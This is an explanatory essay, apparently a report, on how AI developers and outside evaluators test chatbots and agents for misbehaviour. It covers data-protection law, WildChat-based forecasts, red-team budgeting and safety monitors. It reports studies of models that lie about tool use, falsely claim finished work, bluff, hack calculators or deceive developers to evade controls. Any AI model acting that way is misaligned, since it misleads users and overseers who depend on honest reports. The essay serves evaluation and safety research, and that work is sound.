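The same text can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. In one EDPB example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The records are personal data for both, because the agency works on the retailer's behalf and the retailer can identify the customers. In another example, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute, which decides for itself how to use them. Whether those records are personal data for the institute depends on its own means of identifying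 patients.

By analogy, a red-teaming contractor who follows the shop's instructions would be in the agency's position, while an independent safety institute might be in the research institute's. This could give outside evaluators a way to obtain real records. The shop would still have duties, because the EU's highest court has ruled that an organisation collecting personal data must tell the people concerned who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. The guidelines are not final, and public consultation on them ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

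### What the law requires when the data is personal

A developer that reuses personal data needs a legal ground, such as consent or "legitimate interest", which does not require asking each person first. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out how regulators should assess legitimate interest when companies develop or deploy AI models. It defines development as every stage before deployment, which is broad enough to include tests before release, though it doesn't deal with testing separately.

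The developer must satisfy three conditions:

- It has a lawful interest that it can state precisely and that is real, not speculative. The EDPB's examples include improving the detection of threats to an information system.
- It needs the data to pursue that interest, and no less intrusive method would do.
- People's own interests and rights don't outweigh the developer's. What users could reasonably expect matters here, including what the company told them.

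The legal case for using real prompts depends on whether the developer needs them. If invented prompts would serve as well, the developer has no case for using real ones. It could argue that models recognise most invented tests and that recent records give better forecasts. That argument is strong for a survey of how often failures occur, but weaker for a stress test that an evaluator could write from scratch.

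Regulators also consider whether the amount of data is proportionate. A developer that wants a million conversations to put a tight bound on the rate of a rare failure would have to explain why it needs such a tight bound, and "more data is better" probably would not be a sufficient reason.

The company may also need to check whether a new use of data is compatible with the purpose it was collected for, so the shop should ask whether testing is compatible with handling a complaint. People can object to processing based on legitimate interest, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override theirs. It must also write an impact assessment for high-risk processing.

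The GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data, such as information about health, unless a specific exception applies. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling that when data is collected in bulk and the collector cannot separate sensitive items from the rest, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Any large sample of chats will surely contain someone's diagnosis. A developer could try to filter out such conversations, but would then lose the contexts in which a model gives dangerous medical advice or deepens someone's delusion.

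A user's permission may not cover everyone mentioned in the conversation, either. Someone who asks how to help a brother with a gambling problem has shared the brother's data without his permission.

### A proposed change to the GDPR

These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a position on simplifying them. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, the text would clarify which legal ground companies can use when developing AI and add safeguards for sensitive data.

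The campaign group noyb describes the same text in stronger terms. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports noyb's view that companies using or training AI would be presumed to have an overriding legitimate interest, even in chats from years ago. People could still object. The accounts also conflict on whether the Council would change the definition of personal data. The Paypers reports that the Council would narrow it so that pseudonyms such as user IDs would regularly fall outside the law. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition and added an amendment on pseudonymised data, and Lewis Silkin agrees.

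The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not adopted a position when The Paypers reported on the change. If the change passes, developers may find it easier to reuse old chats, but it would not require them to show those chats to anyone else.

### WildChat as a substitute for private records

Outside evaluators don't have real ChatGPT traffic, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of volunteered chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tested how much worse forecasts become when they are based on WildChat. They drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

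The WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private records. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical WildChat forecast would be about 24 or 4, and a typical forecast from private records about 18 or 6. The WildChat forecasts also predicted which of two models would do better with 63.9% accuracy, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but still wrong more than a third of the time.

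*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories of misbehaviour. It found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, but this measure is as lenient here as it was for OpenAI's own forecasts. The ranking of models within each category is better evidence that the method can tell models apart. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean that the forecasts from WildChat always put the models in the right order.

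WildChat even reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one, although its prompts are much older than the model.

The collection has obvious gaps. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so about 3,000 of every 100,000 conversations an evaluator replays will contain nothing else. People who agree to publish their chats may also avoid subjects they would discuss in private. And a sample of 100,000 is small for rare failures such as GPT-5.2's unsafe replies about extremism, because even a perfectly representative sample of that size would be expected to contain less than one such reply on average.

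An outside evaluator may do worse than OpenAI did with the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the safety systems used in the real product, which an outsider may be unable to reproduce. OpenAI could also measure the error in forecasts based on WildChat because it had the private rates to compare them with. An evaluator testing another company's model can't check a forecast this way. Williams and colleagues also say it is unclear whether WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations, works as well for other developers.

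### Agents and hidden reasoning

Sheahan and Carroll singled out six categories that seem most relevant to agents, including lying about tools, claiming to have finished work, and promising to work in the background. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few of the long, tool-heavy tasks in which such failures arise.

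The figure of 37 is hard to interpret. These six categories make up most of the eight that Sheahan and Carroll class as misalignment, yet the average error they report across all eight is only a factor of 3.6. The two figures can't be averages of the same kind. Sheahan and Carroll call the comparison behind the 37 "raw", which may mean that they left out the usual correction for categories with almost no cases. A few forecasts near zero could then dominate the figure. It is clear enough that forecasts for these categories are worse, but an evaluator should not assume that a typical one will be 37 times worse.

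Even this test used failures in ChatGPT, where people do far less agentic work than in Codex, so it does not show how well WildChat would predict the behaviour of an agent with access to someone's files.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. A model can state a guess as confidently as a known fact, but its reasoning may show that it was unsure. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. With more models, Sheahan and Carroll found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0.

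The loss was much larger than those averages for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled when the grader could not see the reasoning. An evaluator without access could still make a fair estimate of how often a model produces hateful text, but should be much more cautious about estimating how often it bluffs.

### WildChat and Petri rank models almost identically

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers by giving them 10,000 WildChat prompts and using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, in which one model generates scenarios to test another. The two rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. If there were no ties, eight models had the same rank in both, two differed by one place, and one differed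 by two.

This is surprising because Petri looks for deception, self-preservation and other severe problems, while many WildChat users only wanted a quick answer. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. A model's behaviour in ordinary chats may reflect a general tendency towards safety that also governs what it does in a crisis, so evaluators could learn something about severe risks from harmless conversations. Alternatively, common faults such as hallucination and giving in too easily may also drive the overall Petri score. The rankings would then agree because both methods would mostly be measuring the same everyday failures, and neither ranking would reveal much about rare disasters.

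Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. The two rankings might also agree simply because newer models are generally better, since any two tests that reward improvement would then put models in roughly the order of their release. Ranking models released at about the same time, using only Petri's most severe scenarios, could help distinguish these explanations. If the agreement with WildChat disappeared, shared everyday failures would be the better explanation.

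The judge might also favour OpenAI's models, which resemble it in policy and training. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order of the 15 models. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias, so a judge from another developer would be a better check.

### How outsiders could get better data

OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to realistic conversations than outside auditors do. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to help build public collections of conversations from people who consent, particularly long tasks that involve tools and several sessions. Developers would check these collections against private records and publish how far forecasts from the public data miss the real rates, without releasing any private conversation.

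Consent will limit these collections too. Hospitals are unlikely to let staff publish conversations about patients, and fraudsters are unlikely to donate records of their attempts to defraud a shop. A developer could instead run an outside evaluator's grader on its private records and return only the counts. The evaluator could then measure failures that the developer does not track, but would have to trust the developer's choice of records.

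### Incident reports that go to regulators

Legal duties to report serious failures could give testers another source of cases, but a proposed change to EU law would narrow it. The GDPR requires companies to report many personal data breaches, so an agent that sends one customer's address to another could trigger a report. Lewis Silkin says the Council wants to limit this duty to breaches likely to put people at high risk, and to extend the deadline to 96 hours. Regulators would then hear about fewer small leaks, some of which might have warned of larger ones.

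The EU's AI Act adds reporting duties specific to AI. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. However, *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. This will probably delay the incident reports too, since they depend on which systems count as high-risk.

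California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to elicit it.

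Neither law gives outside testers a right to read the reports. California exempts them from its public records law and instead provides for an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information, starting in 2027. A summary might alert testers to a kind of failure they had not considered, but it would not contain the prompts, tool calls or software versions they need to reproduce it. The developer that had the incident already has those records, while its competitors, whose models may have the same fault, would have to work from the summary.

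## Dividing effort between recorded and invented cases

A developer with plenty of records still has to decide how to divide its testing budget between replaying old conversations and inventing new frauds. Software engineers faced a similar choice long before chatbots existed, and some analysed it mathematically.

### Testing in proportion to use

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, wanted testers to work from an *operational profile*, a list of all a program's operations with the probability of each. In Musa's (1999) example, fax calls make up 15% of a telephone system's use, so a tester with 1,000 test cases would use 150 of them for fax calls. With this approach, a team that has to stop testing early will have tested the most-used operations most, as Musa (1993) explained in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*.

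These probabilities are the weights *w*ₛ used earlier for the shop. Replay also uses weights but takes them directly from traffic, which suits a chatbot because nobody could list everything people ask it to do.

Musa's method has the same weakness as replay. Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, points out that a reliability estimate may no longer hold when new services or changes in users' behaviour alter how people use a system. A tester who has kept a separate failure rate for each operation can recalculate the overall rate with new weights, but a new service such as the shop's refund tool has no failure rate until someone tests it.

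### When looking for failures works better

Testing software in proportion to its expected use was controversial. In a development method called Cleanroom, programmers generally relied on tests based on expected use to reveal bugs, rather than searching for them. One critic said this would lead to false confidence, and experienced developers of flight-control software found the idea disturbing.

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared sampling in proportion to use, which they called "operational testing", with hunting for failures, which they called "debug testing". Earlier studies had mostly compared methods by their chance of finding at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues instead calculated how often the program would still fail after the testers had fixed everything they found.

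In their model, each fault makes the program fail on a certain set of inputs, and one repair fixes the whole set. (They avoid the word "fault", because programmers can often repair the same failure in different ways.) Fault *i* has a failure rate *q*ᵢ, the chance that an ordinary use triggers it, and a detection rate *d*ᵢ, the chance that one debug test does. If all *T* tests miss the fault, it adds *q*ᵢ to the final failure rate. If any test finds it, it adds nothing. The expected failure rate after testing and repair is therefore

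Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ)ᵀ for debug testing, and

Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)ᵀ for operational testing.

With a single fault, debug testing is better whenever *d* is greater than *q*. If debug tests take more effort than sampled ones, *d* must exceed *q* by a larger margin. For rare faults, a debug test that takes 50 times as much effort as a sampled one must be more than 50 times as likely to trigger the fault.

With several faults, the better method can depend on how long testing lasts. In one of the paper's examples, a program has one large fault that affects 1 use in 1,000 and 19 small ones that each affect 1 in 10,000. Debug testers divide their effort equally among 20 parts of the program. They have a 5% chance per test of finding the large fault when they test the right part, but they almost never find the small ones. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 2.26 per 1,000 with debug testing and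 2.50 with operational testing. The two rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, operational testing has reduced the rate to 0.7, while debug testing is still at 1.9 because it has probably found none of the small faults. The tester can't tell when to switch methods, since that depends on faults nobody has found yet.

Frankl and colleagues also worked out how a debug tester should divide attention between faults. Suppose the tester can make one fault easier to find only by making another harder to find by the same amount. Moving a little attention from fault 1 to fault 2 helps if

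*q*₁(1 − *d*₁)ᵀ⁻¹ < *q*₂(1 − *d*₂)ᵀ⁻¹.

Each side is a fault's failure rate multiplied by the chance that all the other tests miss it. With only one test, the tester should use it on the most common fault. As the number of tests grows, more of them would only find that fault again, so the tester should spread them more widely. A small red-teaming budget should therefore go to the most important suspected failure, and a large one should cover many.

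### Many repairs and little improvement

Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which testers keep finding and fixing faults that users rarely encounter, so the team looks productive but the product barely improves.

They illustrate this with a program that has one fault affecting 1% of uses and five affecting 0.1% each. The aim is to reduce the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1% or less with six tests. In one scenario, debug testers try once to find each fault, with a 50% chance of finding each small one and a 1% chance of finding the large one. They find at least one fault 97% of the time, compared with 9% for operational testers. Yet operational testing reaches the target more often, in 5.8% of cases compared with 4.1% for debug testing, because it has six chances to find the large fault.

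An AI red team could have the same problem if it collected hundreds of successful jailbreaks that no user would ever send. But in the model, a fault matters only if it causes frequent failures. Frankl and colleagues suggest applying the model separately to failures of different severity. Another way to account for severity is to multiply each *q*ᵢ outside the bracket by *c*ᵢ, the severity of one such failure.

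Suppose the shop's agent gives a rude reply once in 20,000 conversations, and each one costs £10 in lost goodwill. Suppose also that once in 10 million conversations it refunds every order in the system, which costs £1 million. Over 10 million conversations, the shop can expect 500 rude replies, costing £5,000 in total, and one mass refund. Preventing the mass refund is therefore worth 200 times as much as preventing all the rude replies, even though a mass refund is 500 times as rare as a rude reply.

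Operational testing has little chance of finding a failure that rare, so Frankl and colleagues conclude that only debug testing has a realistic chance. However, debug testing cannot show that it has succeeded, because a team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Demonstrating success would take an impractical amount of operational testing.

They also cite preliminary work on how results vary between programs. Under plausible assumptions, debug testers who outperform operational testing on average still get more variable results and are more likely to leave a program with an unacceptably high failure rate. This is a reason for a developer to keep some operational testing even if it trusts its red team.

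### How far the model applies to AI

The model assumes that testers notice every failure, that each repair works perfectly, that each failing input belongs to only one fault, and that all testers would make the same repair. It also assumes that the program always responds to the same input in the same way. Frankl and colleagues admit that several of these assumptions are unrealistic even for ordinary software.

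They are less realistic for AI because models vary their replies and graders miss failures. For example, if a test has a 5% chance of using a dangerous prompt, the model misbehaves on that prompt 10% of the time, and the grader notices half of those failures, the test's chance of detecting the failure is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.25%.

Repairs are also much less reliable. Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. For instance, researchers have spent over a decade studying altered images that fool image classifiers, with little progress. It is often hard to tell why a model failed, so two teams may repair the same failure differently. Retraining may also fix related failures that nobody tested for, or cause new ones, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o did. The formulas could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

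Frankl and colleagues' general advice still applies to AI. They say that developers should measure how well testers find failures by comparison with operational testing, rather than trust the testers' own judgement. They also see value in using different methods at different stages. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013), in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, later took up the idea of using both kinds of testing.

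### Known and unknown hazards on the road

Carmakers have to test for hazards they know about and search for ones they don't. The standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though no part of the car has broken, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the carmaker knows about them. Carmakers can search for unknown hazards by, for example, driving long distances on real roads or randomly varying the conditions in a simulator. Once they discover a hazard, they can write a test for it, much as an AI developer can turn an incident into a test case.

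The comparison shows that a developer needs to set aside effort for exploration even when its system passes every existing test. But exploration doesn't always require invented cases. A chat log can contain a failure that nobody has noticed, so replaying a random sample of recorded conversations is also a form of exploration. An invented case, meanwhile, can test a hazard that is already known, as when a red-teamer writes another version of a familiar jailbreak.

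The comparison is also weaker because a carmaker can limit the situations a self-driving system has to handle, for example by restricting it to motorways in dry weather, while a general chatbot accepts almost any text. Fraudsters also deliberately look for an agent's weaknesses, whereas a driving hazard such as sunlight at a bad angle for the camera is not deliberate.

### Past and imagined shocks in bank stress tests

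Banks routinely combine recorded and invented cases in stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a crisis. In a historical scenario, the bank applies the market movements of a past crisis, such as that of 2008, to what it owns today. This closely resembles replay, in which testers send an old prompt to a new model. In a hypothetical scenario, the bank invents a shock, such as a fall in property prices combined with a cyberattack.

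Nobody can dismiss a historical scenario as impossible, but a new kind of investment may have no price history, just as the shop has no record of its agent handling refunds. Hypothetical scenarios can cover new risks, although people can dispute how plausible they are. Banks also run reverse stress tests, which start with the bank's failure and work back to possible causes. The shop could likewise start with a mass refund and ask which message, tool error or stolen password could lead to one.

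A red team's search for failures can be useful even if nobody knows how likely the scenarios are. The same is true of a bank stress test, since a bank that would fail in the scenario may decide to hold more capital.

However, a bank can estimate many of its losses by applying new prices to the assets it holds, whereas an AI tester has to run the model, which may respond differently each time and may recognise the scenario as a test. A bank can also set aside money to absorb a loss, but setting money aside cannot undo a leak of every customer's address.

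### Adding failures that recorded agents rarely commit

Testers can also look for gaps in their records and invent cases to fill them. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *STEPSAFE* while training a safety monitor, a model that checks each action an agent proposes and decides whether to allow it, ask a question or stop it. Their recorded agent runs came from existing research collections, so the study offers only indirect evidence about using real customer records.

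The researchers classified each violation by the rule it broke, the agent's mistake, the resulting harm and the source of the pressure to misbehave. They then used GPT-5.6 to write 512 unsafe runs. Of these, 184 targeted categories with too few examples, and 328 targeted errors the monitor was making. Each unsafe run had a harmless version that was identical until the decisive action, so the monitor could not learn to stop every agent that came near a sensitive task.

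The additions made rare failures much more common among the unsafe runs. The share with reporting faults, in which an agent misstates or omits something important about what happened, rose 7.9-fold, and the share involving pressure from an agent's stored memory rose 2.7-fold. These multiples depend on how rare each category was at first. A rise from 0.5% to about 4%, for example, would be a 7.9-fold increase. The figures describe the training data and do not show how often real agents make such mistakes.

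Gu and colleagues report that adding the red-teamed runs improved every measure in their comparison. The monitor missed fewer violations and raised fewer false alarms. The public benchmarks they used for evaluation contained none of the red-teamed runs, so the improvement is evidence that the broader training data helped with unseen cases.

The result is weaker evidence that breadth caused the improvement. The 512 pairs made up about a third of the runs in the main stage of training, so the monitor may have improved partly because it had more data or because of the harmless twins. Adding 512 pairs of common failures instead would help separate these explanations. The comparison also uses overall scores, which don't show whether the monitor got better at the rare failures. Because Gu and colleagues used the invented cases to train a monitor, the study doesn't show how many more failures a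 developer would find by adding such cases to its tests.

The researchers set out to fill gaps in the data, but it still contained almost no cases of environmental harm or of agents misled by faulty policies. The four classifications allow 12 × 10 × 10 × 8 = 9,600 combinations, far more than 512 pairs could cover, though many may make little sense. The method also cannot find gaps outside its categories. Versions of GPT-5.6 labelled the recorded runs and wrote and reviewed the new ones, so a kind of failure that the model does not recognise could be missed at every stage.

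### Splitting a budget

To illustrate the choice, suppose the shop's agent has two faults. The ordinary one causes a failure once in 20,000 conversations. The catastrophic one appears only in a situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 conversations. The agent fails in 1 in 1,000 of those, so the catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations overall.

If the shop replays a million conversations, it should see about 50 ordinary failures and is almost certain to see at least one. By the sampling formula given earlier, it has a 9.5% chance of seeing the catastrophic failure. If it instead makes 1,000 targeted attempts in the right situation, its chance of seeing the catastrophe is

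1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If its testers have imagined the wrong situation, the chance is zero.

Targeted testing works here because the failure is concentrated in one situation. Each attempt is worth 10,000 random conversations, since the tester doesn't have to wait for the situation to come up. If the same failure could occur in any conversation, the tester would have no particular situation to target, and 1,000 attempts would have only a 0.01% chance of finding it.

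Now suppose that one targeted attempt costs as much as 1,000 replays, because a person has to design it and check the result. The same budget then buys any of these combinations:

| Replays | Targeted attempts | Ordinary failures expected | Chance of catastrophe, right situation | Chance of catastrophe, wrong situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 50 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 500,000 | 500 | 25 | 42% | 4.9% |
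| 100,000 | 900 | 5 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 1,000 | Almost none | 63% | 0% |

If the shop uses its whole budget on one method, targeted attempts are more likely to find the catastrophe as long as the testers have more than a 15% chance of choosing the right situation (9.5 divided by 63). But using the whole budget on targeted attempts would be a mistake, because moving a tenth of it to replays gives a 99.3% chance of seeing the ordinary failure at least once and lowers the chance of finding the catastrophe by only about three percentage points, even if the testers have guessed right.

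A small sample of replays is much less useful for measuring how often the ordinary failure occurs than for finding it. If 50 failures are expected, the count will usually be between about 36 and 64. If five are expected, it will often be anywhere from one to nine. A developer that wants to publish failure rates or compare two models therefore needs many more replays than one that only wants to find out what goes wrong.

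The shop should also hesitate to use all its targeted attempts on one situation. Suppose the failure is equally likely to be in any one of ten situations its testers think of. If they make all 1,000 attempts in one situation, their chance of finding the failure is a tenth of 63%, or 6.3%. If they make 100 attempts in each, their chance is 9.5%, because early attempts in a situation raise the chance of finding the failure more than later ones do. If the failure is in a situation they didn't think of, more attempts at these ten will not help.

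All these figures are based on the assumption that nobody is looking for the catastrophic failure. If attackers are looking for it, that failure deserves far more of the budget than its past frequency suggests.

### Scoring old tests on later incidents

In practice, a developer won't know how likely its testers are to imagine the right situation. It can get some idea by choosing a past date, building tests only from what people knew before then, and counting how many later incidents those tests would have exposed.

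For example, suppose the shop freezes two sets of tests on 1 March, one drawn from its logs and one invented by its staff. By September it has had 40 incidents. The tests from the logs would have exposed 26, and the invented tests would have exposed another six. The invented tests raised coverage from 65% to 80%, which helps the shop decide how much to spend on them. It should also study the eight incidents that neither set covered, because they may have something in common.

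The check is easy to get wrong. If a language model writes the tests, its training data must end before the chosen date, since later data may include reports of the later incidents. Whoever decides whether a test covers an incident should not know which set the test came from. Unreported failures will not count, and six months of incidents will rarely include a catastrophe, so the result is better evidence about common failures than about tail risks.

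OpenAI applied this approach to failure rates when it registered forecasts for GPT-5.4, but it tested its audit on calculator hacking only in hindsight. No published study seems to have frozen an AI red team's tests and then counted how many later incidents they would have exposed.

### Counting new kinds of failure

A red team can also track how many new kinds of failure it finds per thousand tests. If the number falls towards zero, the team may have found nearly every kind, or it may be repeating the same sort of test. The Good–Turing estimate described earlier cannot distinguish these explanations, because it relies on the next test resembling the previous ones.

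One way to check whether the tests cover enough is to change their source, for instance by adding a new language, a different tool or another team. If new kinds of failure appear, the earlier tests were too narrow.

Two teams working separately can also estimate how many kinds of failure they have both missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose team A finds 20 kinds, team B finds 15, and ten are on both lists. Team A has found two-thirds of the kinds that team B found. If it has also found two-thirds of all kinds, there are 30 in total, and since the teams have found 25 between them, about five remain. This assumes that the teams' findings are independent. Teams with similar training tend to find and miss the same failures, which makes the estimate too low.

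AI developers have tried parts of this. OpenAI audited GPT-5.4's traffic for new types of misalignment, but a single measurement does not show how the rate of discovery changes over time. Gu and colleagues counted the examples in each category to decide what to add to training data, but did not use the counts to judge whether a set of tests was too narrow.

### Testers with other experience

Bringing in people from outside the company can also broaden a set of tests. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three public red-teaming exercises held in 2024. The first ran online in September and October and was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make three language models misbehave in set roles, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice or a film guide to reveal the ending.

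The organisers chose the team for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers in the first. That team tested four model owners' office software at a security conference. A third exercise, with the Singapore government's media and technology agency, tested for bias across nine countries and languages.

These exercises show that organisers can recruit large and varied groups to test AI systems. The paper argues that such groups know more than in-house teams about the norms and values of the places where people will use a system. This seems likely, particularly for bias in languages that the developers do not speak, but the paper does not measure how many kinds of failure the public found that in-house testers had missed. The organisers of the first exercise set the scenarios in advance, so participants could try new attacks on the meal planner but could not point out that the real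 danger was in another product.

A developer could measure the benefit by giving its own staff and an outside group the same model and the same amount of time, then comparing the kinds of failure each group finds. Both groups should choose their own situations. The shop could start by asking a few couriers and former customer-service workers how they would cheat its agent, since they have probably seen refund tricks that its programmers have not.
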